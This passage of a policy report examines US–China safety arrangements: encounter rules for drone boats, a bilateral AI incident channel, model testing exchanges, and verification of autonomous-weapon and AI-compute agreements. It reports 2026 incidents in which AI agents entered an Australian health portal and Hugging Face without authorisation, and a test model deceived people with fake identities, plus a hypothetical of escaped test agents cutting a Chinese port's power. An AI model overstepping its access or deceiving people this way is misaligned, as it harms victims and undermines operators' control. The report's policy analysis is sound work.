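**Marking.** Each boat would display its owner's identity and broadcast a radio channel on which a person can be reached. A mark showing the boat's level of autonomy would be less useful, because the owner could change the software without changing the mark. Clear ownership also removes an excuse for seizing the boat. The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew, so a government could argue that an uncrewed boat lacks a warship's immunity. In December 2016, Chinese sailors took a US Navy underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines and returned it five days later.

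The boats are closing at 50 knots, which gives them six minutes to react if they start at 5 nautical miles apart and about 20 seconds if they start at 500 metres. Captains could work with "well clear", but software needs a number, so the fixed distances that the United States rejected in 1972 would suit drone boats better. However, if Chinese officers knew that an American boat always moved away at one mile, they could herd it out of the strait. The rule would therefore have to specify which boat turns, as the ordinary collision rules already do by requiring ships under power that meet head-on to both turn to starboard.

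**Predictable behaviour.** Neither boat would aim a weapon or switch on a targeting radar during the encounter, and both would hold fire unless hit. If a boat lost its link, it would slow down and show two red lights, the existing night signal for a ship that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require. The other side would then know not to read much into the boat's movements. But an enemy would also learn that jamming had worked and that the boat might be easy to capture. A navy might accept that risk for a cheap patrol boat but not for one with secret sensors.

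Six minutes is too short for a call between capitals, so the operators ashore would have to speak directly, over the boats' radios or between their operations centres. If the boats collided anyway, Paparo and Yang would be the natural pair to talk next, since each could order his own side's other vessels nearby to stop. They have met once, which helps, but they would still need a duty officer to answer the call at any hour.

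Zones without armed drones would be much harder to agree on in the Taiwan Strait, which is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A zone wide enough to separate the two navies would keep American craft out of waters that Washington considers international, or Chinese craft away from Taiwan, which Beijing claims.

### A licence for patrols or protection for both sides

Chinese officials often object that the safest rule would be for the United States to stay away. After a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one in the Taiwan Strait in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said that foreign forces could prevent such incidents by not coming close to China. Some Chinese experts compare safety rules to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed, because the US Navy can patrol more often if it knows that encounters will end safely.

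The United States answers that international law permits the patrols, that they will continue in any case, and that the rules protect Chinese crews as much as American ones. The record of 2022 and 2023 supports the second point, since US ships kept sailing through the strait while China had suspended the safety talks. It is harder to know whether better rules would lead to more patrols.

A stronger form of the Chinese objection is that most encounters take place off China's coast, so a rule with the same terms for both sides takes more leverage from China than from the United States. Beijing also benefits from some danger if it makes American captains cautious, but only while Chinese commanders control that danger. CNAS notes that Chinese military doctrine puts great weight on "effective control" in a crisis, and Chinese leaders would have neither control nor leverage if two drones started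 shooting at each other. China should therefore have a greater interest in rules for uncrewed craft than in rules for crewed ships.

China reportedly pressed for the memorandum in autumn 2026 while the United States hesitated, which also suggests that China does not reject such arrangements on principle. The two sides could get around their dispute over access by reusing a clause from the 2014 rules that leaves each government's position on military activities in coastal economic zones unchanged. In an agreement on drones, that clause would let China accept a rule about distance without accepting the patrol. If China still refused, the United States could adopt the rules alone, as CNAS suggests, and publish how its boats behave when they lose contact. Chinese commanders could then compare the published behaviour with what they see on radar.

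## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents. Military hotlines offer little help when an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer network, because the agent may belong to a private company and the armed forces of its home country may know nothing about it. By early December neither government appeared to have published any rules for using the new channel.

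### The talks that failed in 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reports that both sides called the meeting "constructive". The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, such as export controls on advanced chips. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* found very limited consensus and no agreement in the Chinese account.

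Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for Beijing, with support from the technology agencies. An American who wanted to know how Chinese companies test their models could easily have faced a diplomat who had come to discuss chips. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks, like earlier ones on climate, mainly as a way to steady relations. Washington treated them as a matter of national security and technology governance.

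In August 2024 a Chinese press release indicated that there would be a second round of the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The Biden administration left office without holding one, although the two presidents made a statement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November.

### The revival in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That spring, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had shown how much better AI had become at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Such a tool in private hands threatens both governments. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments worried about misuse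 by terrorists and criminal gangs.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a first meeting might at best settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. In early September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reported that both countries signed principles on emerging technologies there.

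The first formal round was held in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it alongside their trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent had focused on creating the incident channel.

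Attaching AI to the trade talks gave the two governments a team that already met regularly, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the work on AI.

### The Washington texts

Each government published its own account of the summit on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
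| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident line | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses only "AI". CBS News reported that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people in every field. An official who read the American text in that sense could conclude that no existing model could cause an "SI incident". The White House clearly means AI in general, so the dispute is mostly about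 prestige. Still, the channel's rules should define an incident without relying on either term.

The two texts match closely apart from the name. They show that both governments want a channel, which is more than the Geneva talks achieved, but they contain almost nothing about how it would work.

### What happened in November

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what these would be, he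 said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

The promised dialogue was to be a meeting of officials, separate from the Shenzhen summit. Taiwan's United Daily News reported shortly after the summit that the officials would meet on 27 November. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the meeting as due that month. No public account of the meeting seems to have followed, so whether it took place or produced anything is unconfirmed.

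A new US–China working group on farm trade did meet in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the results the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The silence about the AI meeting might therefore mean that it was postponed, or that the two governments preferred not to publicise a more sensitive subject. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gives them another chance to announce terms.

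### What the governments have not defined

Bessent has said either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that the real questions were what counts as an incident and who would staff each end of the channel. He asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

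"Its models" is also ambiguous. A criminal in Shanghai might use an American model, and a company in Texas might run a Chinese model that anyone can download. Each government could claim the other should have sent the warning. A clearer rule would give the duty to warn to the country where the operator is, because its authorities can order the operator to stop.

The fullest list of open questions comes from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account with links to Chinese state television. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published in October, the account cited people involved in China's negotiations and reported that the two sides should first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They should then settle which events to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. These were proposals for the November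 meeting, not agreed terms.

US and Chinese experts have done some groundwork outside government. In the 13th round of an unofficial dialogue, they discussed how to grade AI risks and what "loss of control" means, and practised on scenarios, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*. Negotiators could build on that work.

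### A worked design

A channel that answered these questions might have six parts. The time limits below are illustrative.

| Part | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Domestic reporting duty | A company tells its own government within 24 hours of finding signs that its AI system has entered an outside network or deceived outsiders without permission |
| Severity threshold | The government alerts the other side if the system reached people or computers there and at least one warning sign is present |
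| Technical contact | Computer security specialists are on duty at all hours and confirm receipt within an hour |
| Political contact | A named official close to each leader receives every alert that involves military or essential services |
| First message | The sender gives the known facts, the unknowns, the steps taken and the time of the next message |
| Follow-up | The sender gives daily updates until the incident is over and a written account within 30 days |

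The channel depends on a domestic duty to report incidents, because a government cannot pass on what a company has not told it. Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Much of its definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it might not cover an agent that quietly reads another government's files. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first while federal action was slow. California cannot set up a channel with Beijing itself, but a broader reporting duty in the state would reach many of the most important American developers.

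**Threshold.** Three warning signs would cover most dangerous cases: the system is still running outside its operator's control, the target belongs to the armed forces or an essential service such as electricity, or the other government could reasonably mistake the event for an attack. If companies filed 200 reports a year and the government forwarded only the 10 that showed at least one of these signs, each alert would get attention. If it forwarded all 200, the specialists receiving them would soon treat them as routine.

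**Contacts.** Specialists can compare network addresses and times without waiting for their leaders to agree on a position. Because specialists cannot promise that their country will refrain from attacking, the political contact has to receive the same facts at the same time. Bessent and He could supervise the arrangement, but their main work is economic. A senior member of the US National Security Council and a counterpart in the Chinese Communist Party's foreign affairs office would be closer to crisis decisions.

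**First message.** It should be short enough to send before anyone understands the cause. For example:

> At 03:10 UTC an AI agent operated by a US company entered the computers at the attached addresses. The company ended the agent's access at 09:40. We have found no sign that any US agency ordered this. We do not yet know whether the agent copied data. We will send the next message at 18:00 UTC.

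The message leaves out the method of entry and the name of the model. The addresses and times let the other side find the intrusion in its own records. If its engineers cannot fix the weakness without knowing more, the technical contacts can discuss it later.

### The agent incidents of 2026

On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. A rule requiring the company to report within a day of finding out would have cut the delay to between 45 and 75 days, depending on the date in August, a saving of at most 39 days. A channel between governments could not have shortened the rest of the delay, because it came before OpenAI knew about the intrusion.

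As this case shows, developers who must report only what they find have an incentive not to look. The rule should also require them to check regularly which systems their agents have accessed, and to keep the records needed for those checks.

Another weakness is that a developer may not know at first that its own agents are behind an attack, as happened in July. Over three days, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 700 agents in the attack. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until four days later, according to its technical report on the incident.

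If the victim had been in China, the United States would not have sent an alert under this design before 20 July. The channel therefore needs a second type of message that lets the victim's government ask whether the other side recognises the activity. American officials could then pass the addresses to cloud companies and AI developers, which might find the source within hours.

According to ChinaTechNews, it emerged in August that an Anthropic model in a British security test had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. The reporting duty should cover deception because the model targeted people as well as computers. If nobody in China was affected, the case would not justify an alert to Beijing, but specialists could still use it when comparing how they test models.

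### An accident that looks like an attack

According to The Straits Times, researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the field lacks concrete scenarios of how AI errors could lead to war. The following case is a hypothetical example of such a scenario.

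Suppose American and Chinese warships are shadowing each other near Taiwan while an American company tests a group of AI agents on a practice network. A set-up mistake lets the agents out, and they reach the computers that control electricity at a port in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan. The port, which Chinese warships use, loses power. Technicians there see hundreds of connections from American data centres, and their commanders know that an attacker would want to disable the port first.

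Without a channel, the Chinese government has to decide how to respond based on that evidence alone. It might cut power to an American base in retaliation, or order its ships to sea before another attack. With the channel, its technical contact sends the addresses to Washington. The American duty team asks the cloud company which customer is using those machines, and the customer stops every agent. Washington then reports the time of the shutdown, and the technicians in Fujian can confirm that the connections ended at that time.

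A government that had ordered an attack could stop it and call it an accident. But the shutdown would still remove the most urgent reason to strike back and give China time to examine the records. The benefit depends on how fast the cloud company can identify its customer. If that takes three days, the message will arrive too late. A reporting duty would therefore need to cover cloud companies as well as AI developers.

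Officials have misread an intrusion during a crisis before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The United States did not retaliate against Iraq for the intrusions, partly because they had caused no damage that forced a quick decision, whereas the power failure in Fujian would leave officials less time to decide.

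### Suspicion in Beijing and Washington

Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected more restrictions whatever happened. Washington announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that Washington would use an honest report of an accident to justify more restrictions.

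Distrust also affects security matters on which the two governments might otherwise cooperate. CISS describes US restrictions on Chinese robots and power equipment. It also describes a Chinese finding of an alleged backdoor in Claude, after which the technology company Alibaba banned internal use of Claude. CISS warns that such actions could undermine the dialogue.

The rules could reduce this fear by stating that an alert is not an admission of legal responsibility and by imposing identical duties on both sides, but they cannot stop Washington from using what it learns. China still has its own reason to want warnings, since most of the agent incidents disclosed in 2026 involved American companies. Detailed questions from people close to its negotiators also suggest that Beijing sees the channel as more than a trap.

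The US government worries about giving away its lead. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", CBS News reported. A warning does tell China that an American agent was able to enter a particular network. If Chinese engineers were going to find the intrusion anyway, the United States loses little by telling them first. The harder cases are intrusions that China would probably never notice, which American officials will be tempted not to disclose.

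Trump's confidence that the US leads in AI may also make talks easier. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that this belief gives the president more room to approve them, though Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Alerts that mislead or never arrive

An alert can be wrong because a company has misread its own records. This usually does little harm, since the other side only has to check some computers, not prepare for war. A false assurance is more dangerous because a government might disguise a real attack as a runaway agent to delay the response. A government should therefore never use its first message to ask the victim to lower its defences, and the victim should be free to disconnect its systems and investigate. The excuse would also quickly lose credibility if several such accidents hit military targets.

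Governments may withhold alerts. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitoring stations had detected the radiation. Within months, states signed a convention that requires them to notify other countries of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. A similar duty for AI incidents would be harder to enforce, because other countries can detect radiation, while an intrusion may leave few traces.

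A channel can still be useful if governments hide some incidents. A victim cannot retaliate for an intrusion it has not noticed. The greatest danger comes from an intrusion that the victim has noticed and misunderstood, and the other government then has a strong reason to explain. Hiding an intrusion does harm when the victim discovers it months later and concludes that the silence was deliberate.

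The line may also go unanswered, as American calls to China did after the 2001 aircraft collision and the 2023 balloon incident. In 2015 the two countries agreed on a hotline for cybercrime, but the talks that supported it stopped after 2017. An AI channel would be more likely to survive if specialists used it every week for tests and minor notices and could confirm receipt without political permission. If China still didn't answer in a crisis, the United States could publish the facts it had tried to send. Chinese officials would at least see them, but a public message would make it harder for both governments to change their account later.

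A US–China channel would not cover other countries, so it would not have helped Australia, the victim of the most serious known intrusion into a government system. When a reporter asked whether the US–China dialogue was enough for global governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A universal system would take far longer to negotiate. Meanwhile, the two governments could publish their message format, and the United States could promise to send any country that an American AI agent has entered the same warning it would send China. National computer emergency teams already exchange technical warnings across borders, so most governments have someone who could receive it.

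### Testing models before release

Because an alert comes only after a system has done something wrong, Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release. Nothing he has said suggests that officials from either country would test the other's models.

The number of attempts a tester allows is one practice worth comparing. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably report a failure, while a tester who allows ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one success.

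A first exercise could use a model that anyone can download. American and Chinese institutes would test it separately under the same written procedure and compare their results. Any differences would come from their methods or equipment, since both would be testing the same model. Neither side would reveal anything about an unreleased model. The test tasks are more sensitive than the model, because a developer can use a collection of hacking problems to train a model to hack better.

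Governments can also use test results in their commercial rivalry. In September 2025 the testing centre at NIST published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they were less capable and less secure than American ones. The commerce secretary used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. Chinese officials will probably be wary of an exchange that supplies material for such announcements. An agreement to discuss procedures privately and publish no rankings from the exchange would help.

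Exchanging practices does not oblige any company to follow them. Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared minimum requirements would be harder to agree on than an exchange of practices, especially while Trump resists new restrictions on the industry.

The easiest minimum standard for both countries to accept may be one for containing AI tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation that should have kept them isolated. American and Chinese specialists could compare how they separate a test network from the internet, who monitors it, and what shuts it down. Better isolation does not make a model more capable, and each country would be safer if the other's tests were contained.

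## Verification and the conditions for a lasting agreement

Two governments can test a hotline by calling each other. A promise about autonomous weapons is much harder to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval may look the same as one that doesn't. Checking matters most when a promise requires a government to give up something useful, such as a weapon, because it wants to know that its rival has done the same.

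### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

Suppose a treaty required a person to approve every attack, and Chinese inspectors came to an American base to examine a drone. They could see its cameras, radio and missiles, but couldn't tell from these whether a person had to approve each attack, because the same hardware can also attack targets picked by software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a paper for a group of scientists who favour a ban, Gubrud and Altmann warn that converting such a drone to autonomous operation could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

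Reading a weapon's software would not be enough to verify compliance. Armed forces would consider it far too intrusive, and the owner could install a different version after the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that a software update is much quicker than building more missiles or enrichment plants, and that it can reach many weapons at once. If inspectors find no enrichment plant, that will probably still be true a month later, but a finding that a weapon has no autonomous mode is reliable only for the day of the inspection.

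A ban on all armed uncrewed craft would be easier to verify, because bomb bays and guns are visible. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, would prefer such a ban but thinks it is too late for one, since about 40 countries already own armed drones.

### What inspectors can check

| Object of the check | What it can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | Whether drone boats keep their distance from other ships | How the same boats would behave in a war |
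| Number and type of hardware | How many armed craft a country has, and their size, range and weapons | Whether a person or software selects the targets |
| Sealed logs of attacks | Whether someone gave a command before the weapon fired | Whether that person made a real decision |
| Computing power used in training | Whether a country is training a very large AI model | Small models, which may be enough for a drone |

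Behaviour is easiest to check at sea, where a rival navy can watch it. Watching behaviour does not help verify the software inside a nuclear command centre. Limits on hardware are reliable but broad. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that if governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software these use. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missiles because a missile is easier to see than the type of warhead inside it. A ban on all small armed drones would also deprive armies of the ones that people control.

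### Sealed records of attacks

Gubrud and Altmann's solution is to check human control after an attack. Their method relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file in any way produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. For a remotely controlled drone, the scheme would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records the video on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
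2. A device with a publicly known design calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the command.
3. The console sends the code to a similar device on the drone, which also logs when the weapon fired.
4. An international organisation collects the codes. Months later it chooses some attacks, asks for the full records and calculates the codes again.

The codes will not match if a government has edited a record, and the times will show whether the drone fired before anyone gave a command.

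At first the inspectors see only codes, from which a rival nation can learn nothing about tactics or equipment. The full records reveal more, including how well the drone's sensors work. Altmann would therefore withhold the records from inspectors until they no longer matter for the fighting, though probably not for much longer than a year.

A matching code proves that nobody changed the record after sealing it, but the record may have been misleading from the start. A government could have an operator press a button for every target the software picked, or use drones it never registered. Altmann lists signs that should prompt a check, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. He acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

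Jamming also makes verification harder. A drone that destroys itself in the attack would have to send its data to the console just beforehand, which is when many drones in Ukraine lose their link. An honest army might then be unable to prove that it complied, and a dishonest one could blame jamming for the missing data.

The scheme also assumes that a person must approve each attack, which is stricter than the text the Geneva experts agreed on in September 2026. Under that text, the record would also need to include the limits a commander set in advance.

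This scheme is closer to use than the others for weapons. Armed forces already record their remote attacks, the software for calculating codes is in everyday use, and Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. But the devices still need development and testing, and no armed force is publicly known to have adopted them. Researchers have proposed similar methods for other weapons. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), for example, describes a "Warhead Passport" meant to let states check compliance with treaty rules without exposing secrets.

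Rivals could use sealed records before they have a treaty, with a trusted third party holding the codes. After the ramming in the South China Sea, the US Navy could send China a hash of the boat's log as soon as it recovered the log. If the Navy released the log a month later, China could confirm that nobody had edited it in the meantime.

### Inspecting only the part that fires

Sealed records expose a violation only after an attack. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) explores ways to check a weapon beforehand without giving inspectors access to all of it. It divides the weapon into closed zones, which inspectors may not examine, and open "verification zones". In a drone, the open zone would be the subsystem that releases the weapons, and inspectors would trace where its commands come from. If a command to fire could come from a closed zone, they would have to assume that AI might be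 giving it. A checkpoint between the zones could let target coordinates through from the navigation software but block an order to fire.

Inspectors could also just look for AI chips, which would reveal less about the design. But ordinary processors can also run AI programs, usually more slowly, and that may be fast enough for a small drone. The distinction between AI chips and ordinary processors has also become less useful since 2021, because manufacturers now build AI functions into many ordinary phone processors.

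To detect later changes, inspectors could keep a hash of the open zone's code. They could also attach a sensor that picks up the faint electromagnetic radiation electronics give off when running a program. Mittelsteadt cites Pentagon-funded research in which a nearly identical method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. The sensor would be harder to use on a drone in combat, because radar jammers and worn circuits also change the signal.

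A cheater could add a hidden connection, or send a machine's decision down the channel that inspectors believe a person uses. The method also shows a rival how the firing mechanism works, which could help the rival hack the weapon. It is further from use than sealed records because the parts of existing weapons are closely connected, so engineers would have to redesign the weapons. Mittelsteadt calls his report "a list of possibilities, not answers".

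### Monitoring the largest AI projects

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, deal with a different object, the development and mass use of the most powerful AI models. Their proposals cover projects that use thousands of specialised chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that the declared work follows the rules and that no large undeclared work is going on. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence:

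- security features in the chips, which log what the chips do
- devices on the network, which intercept the data that chips exchange
- sensors that measure quantities such as electricity use, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work
- programmes that encourage staff to report violations
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

Inspectors can use the sensors to check a company's declared computing, much as in an audit. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. The company declares work that needs 600,000, but the electricity readings show that the chips were busy almost the whole time. About a third of the computing is unexplained, and the inspectors can ask what it was for. But if the readings are accurate only to within 5%, 45,000 chip-days could go unnoticed, which is the work of 500 chips over the same period.

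The easiest way to cheat may be to build an undeclared data centre. The early nuclear inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Employees and intelligence agencies are the most likely sources of evidence about such sites, which is one reason to combine layers of verification.

The secrets at risk are very valuable because a stolen model is ready to use. Baker and colleagues want the analysis run on secure machines that give inspectors the result but not the underlying data. They believe states could start using the verification layers that rely on people fairly soon, but they expect that skilled cheats could evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

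Work published in 2026 has made the designs more detailed but has not closed that gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic in a way both parties could trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools a treaty would most need, including on-chip meters and proof of how a model was trained, are still at the research stage. No trial between rival governments is publicly known.

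Export controls may provide the first practical test. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location from how long it takes to answer trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. A chip that replies within four thousandths of a second must be within 600 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. Delaying the reply could make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

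A Chinese admiral could not use any of these methods to learn whether an American drone boat chooses its own targets. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), another survey of such methods, leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, and a drone may need nothing more powerful. Monitoring computing power therefore belongs more in the US–China talks on advanced AI than in the Geneva talks on weapons.

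### When keeping a rule pays

A government that weighs only its own costs and benefits will keep a rule if

p × L > G,

where p is the chance of detection, L the loss if caught and G the gain from cheating. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the chance of detection must exceed 10/40, or 25%. If the loss falls to 20, it must exceed 50%. If the loss is less than 10, even certain detection will not deter.

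Inspection can therefore work without being perfect. Suppose an army carries out 200 drone attacks, four of them without a person's approval, and inspectors check 20 records at random. If every bad record exposes the violation, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197) ≈ 35%.

That is enough to deter cheating in this example. If the army cheats only twice for the same gain, the chance of detection drops to 19%, and the inspectors would have to check 30 records to raise it to 28%.

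Several weak checks can also add up. Three independent checks that each have a 10% chance of catching a violation together have a 27% chance. But a cheater will look for a way around them. Baker and colleagues note that an inspection system is only as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 60% of violations in declared data centres and 5% of those in hidden ones, a government that wants to cheat will build a hidden one.

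The formula does not account for how quickly a violation is detected. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator whom Mittelsteadt quotes, wanted verification to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to keep the other side from benefiting. A navy, for example, would need to learn of its rival's autonomous boats before losing a battle to them.

No court can punish the United States or China for breaking an agreement, so the usual penalty is that the other side stops complying too. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This penalty no longer deters a government that believes its rival is already cheating.

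The formula also does not allow for accidents. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides soon abandoned the limits they had observed on bombing cities. A software fault could similarly cause an accidental violation of a rule on autonomous weapons, so an agreement needs a procedure for explaining violations as well as for finding them.

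Finally, leaders have to guess all three numbers. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, the scientists Gubrud and Altmann argue that inspections and sealed records would make the risks of cheating outweigh its "uncertain and hypothetical" military benefits. The hit rates reported for drones with autonomous guidance in Ukraine make some of those benefits less hypothetical.

### Why some bans held without inspection

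Scharre and Lamberth examined past attempts to control weapons and found that success depends on whether states want a ban and whether the ban is workable. Whether states want it depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising it seems. Whether it is workable depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can comply with it, whether states can observe each other's compliance, and how many states have to take part.

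| Ban | Military value | Clarity of the rule | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Low, because lasers that dazzle temporarily remain legal | High | None | It has held |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Moderate, and higher on a long land border | High | Members report on their stockpiles; campaign groups monitor them | Most members comply; several have left |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Moderate to high | A simple ban with a complicated definition | Similar to those for mines | Most members comply; major military powers stayed out |
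| Biological weapons (1972) | Low for most armies, because the effects are hard to control | High for weapons, low for research | No routine inspections | Most states comply; the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |

The ban on blinding lasers has survived without inspectors because armies gave up little. In their CNAS report, Scharre and Lamberth attribute its success to its narrow scope and its focus on a weapon's intended purpose, which stays the same when the technology changes. Negotiators in Geneva, however, describe autonomous weapons without regard to their intended purpose. This description is harder to evade by relabelling a weapon, but it also covers many weapons that armies value.

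The Soviet Union cheated on the ban on biological weapons even though the weapons had little military value. The equipment that makes vaccines or beer can also produce biological agents, so other governments could not easily tell what a laboratory was for. Autonomous weapons pose the same problem because the forbidden and permitted versions share equipment. They are also more useful in battle than biological weapons, which gives governments more reason to cheat.

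Complete bans have held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Limits on submarines and on bombing from the air both permitted some uses, and both broke down. This favours a flat ban on autonomous attacks against people over a duty to use "appropriate" judgement. A soldier can tell when someone has broken a flat ban without having to decide what counts as appropriate, which lawyers could dispute for years.

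### Why states left the landmine treaty

In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five gave as their main reason the threat from Russia, which had invaded Ukraine and had never joined the treaty. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long, and mines can slow an invading army at little cost. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the mine treaty.

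Better inspections would not have prevented these departures, because nobody had accused the five states of cheating. The states had changed their minds about how useful mines were, and the treaty had never bound the country they feared. They could also leave legally with six months' notice, which damages a government much less than being caught cheating.

If a state is fighting when the treaty's six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. Ukraine therefore announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text contains no right to do so.

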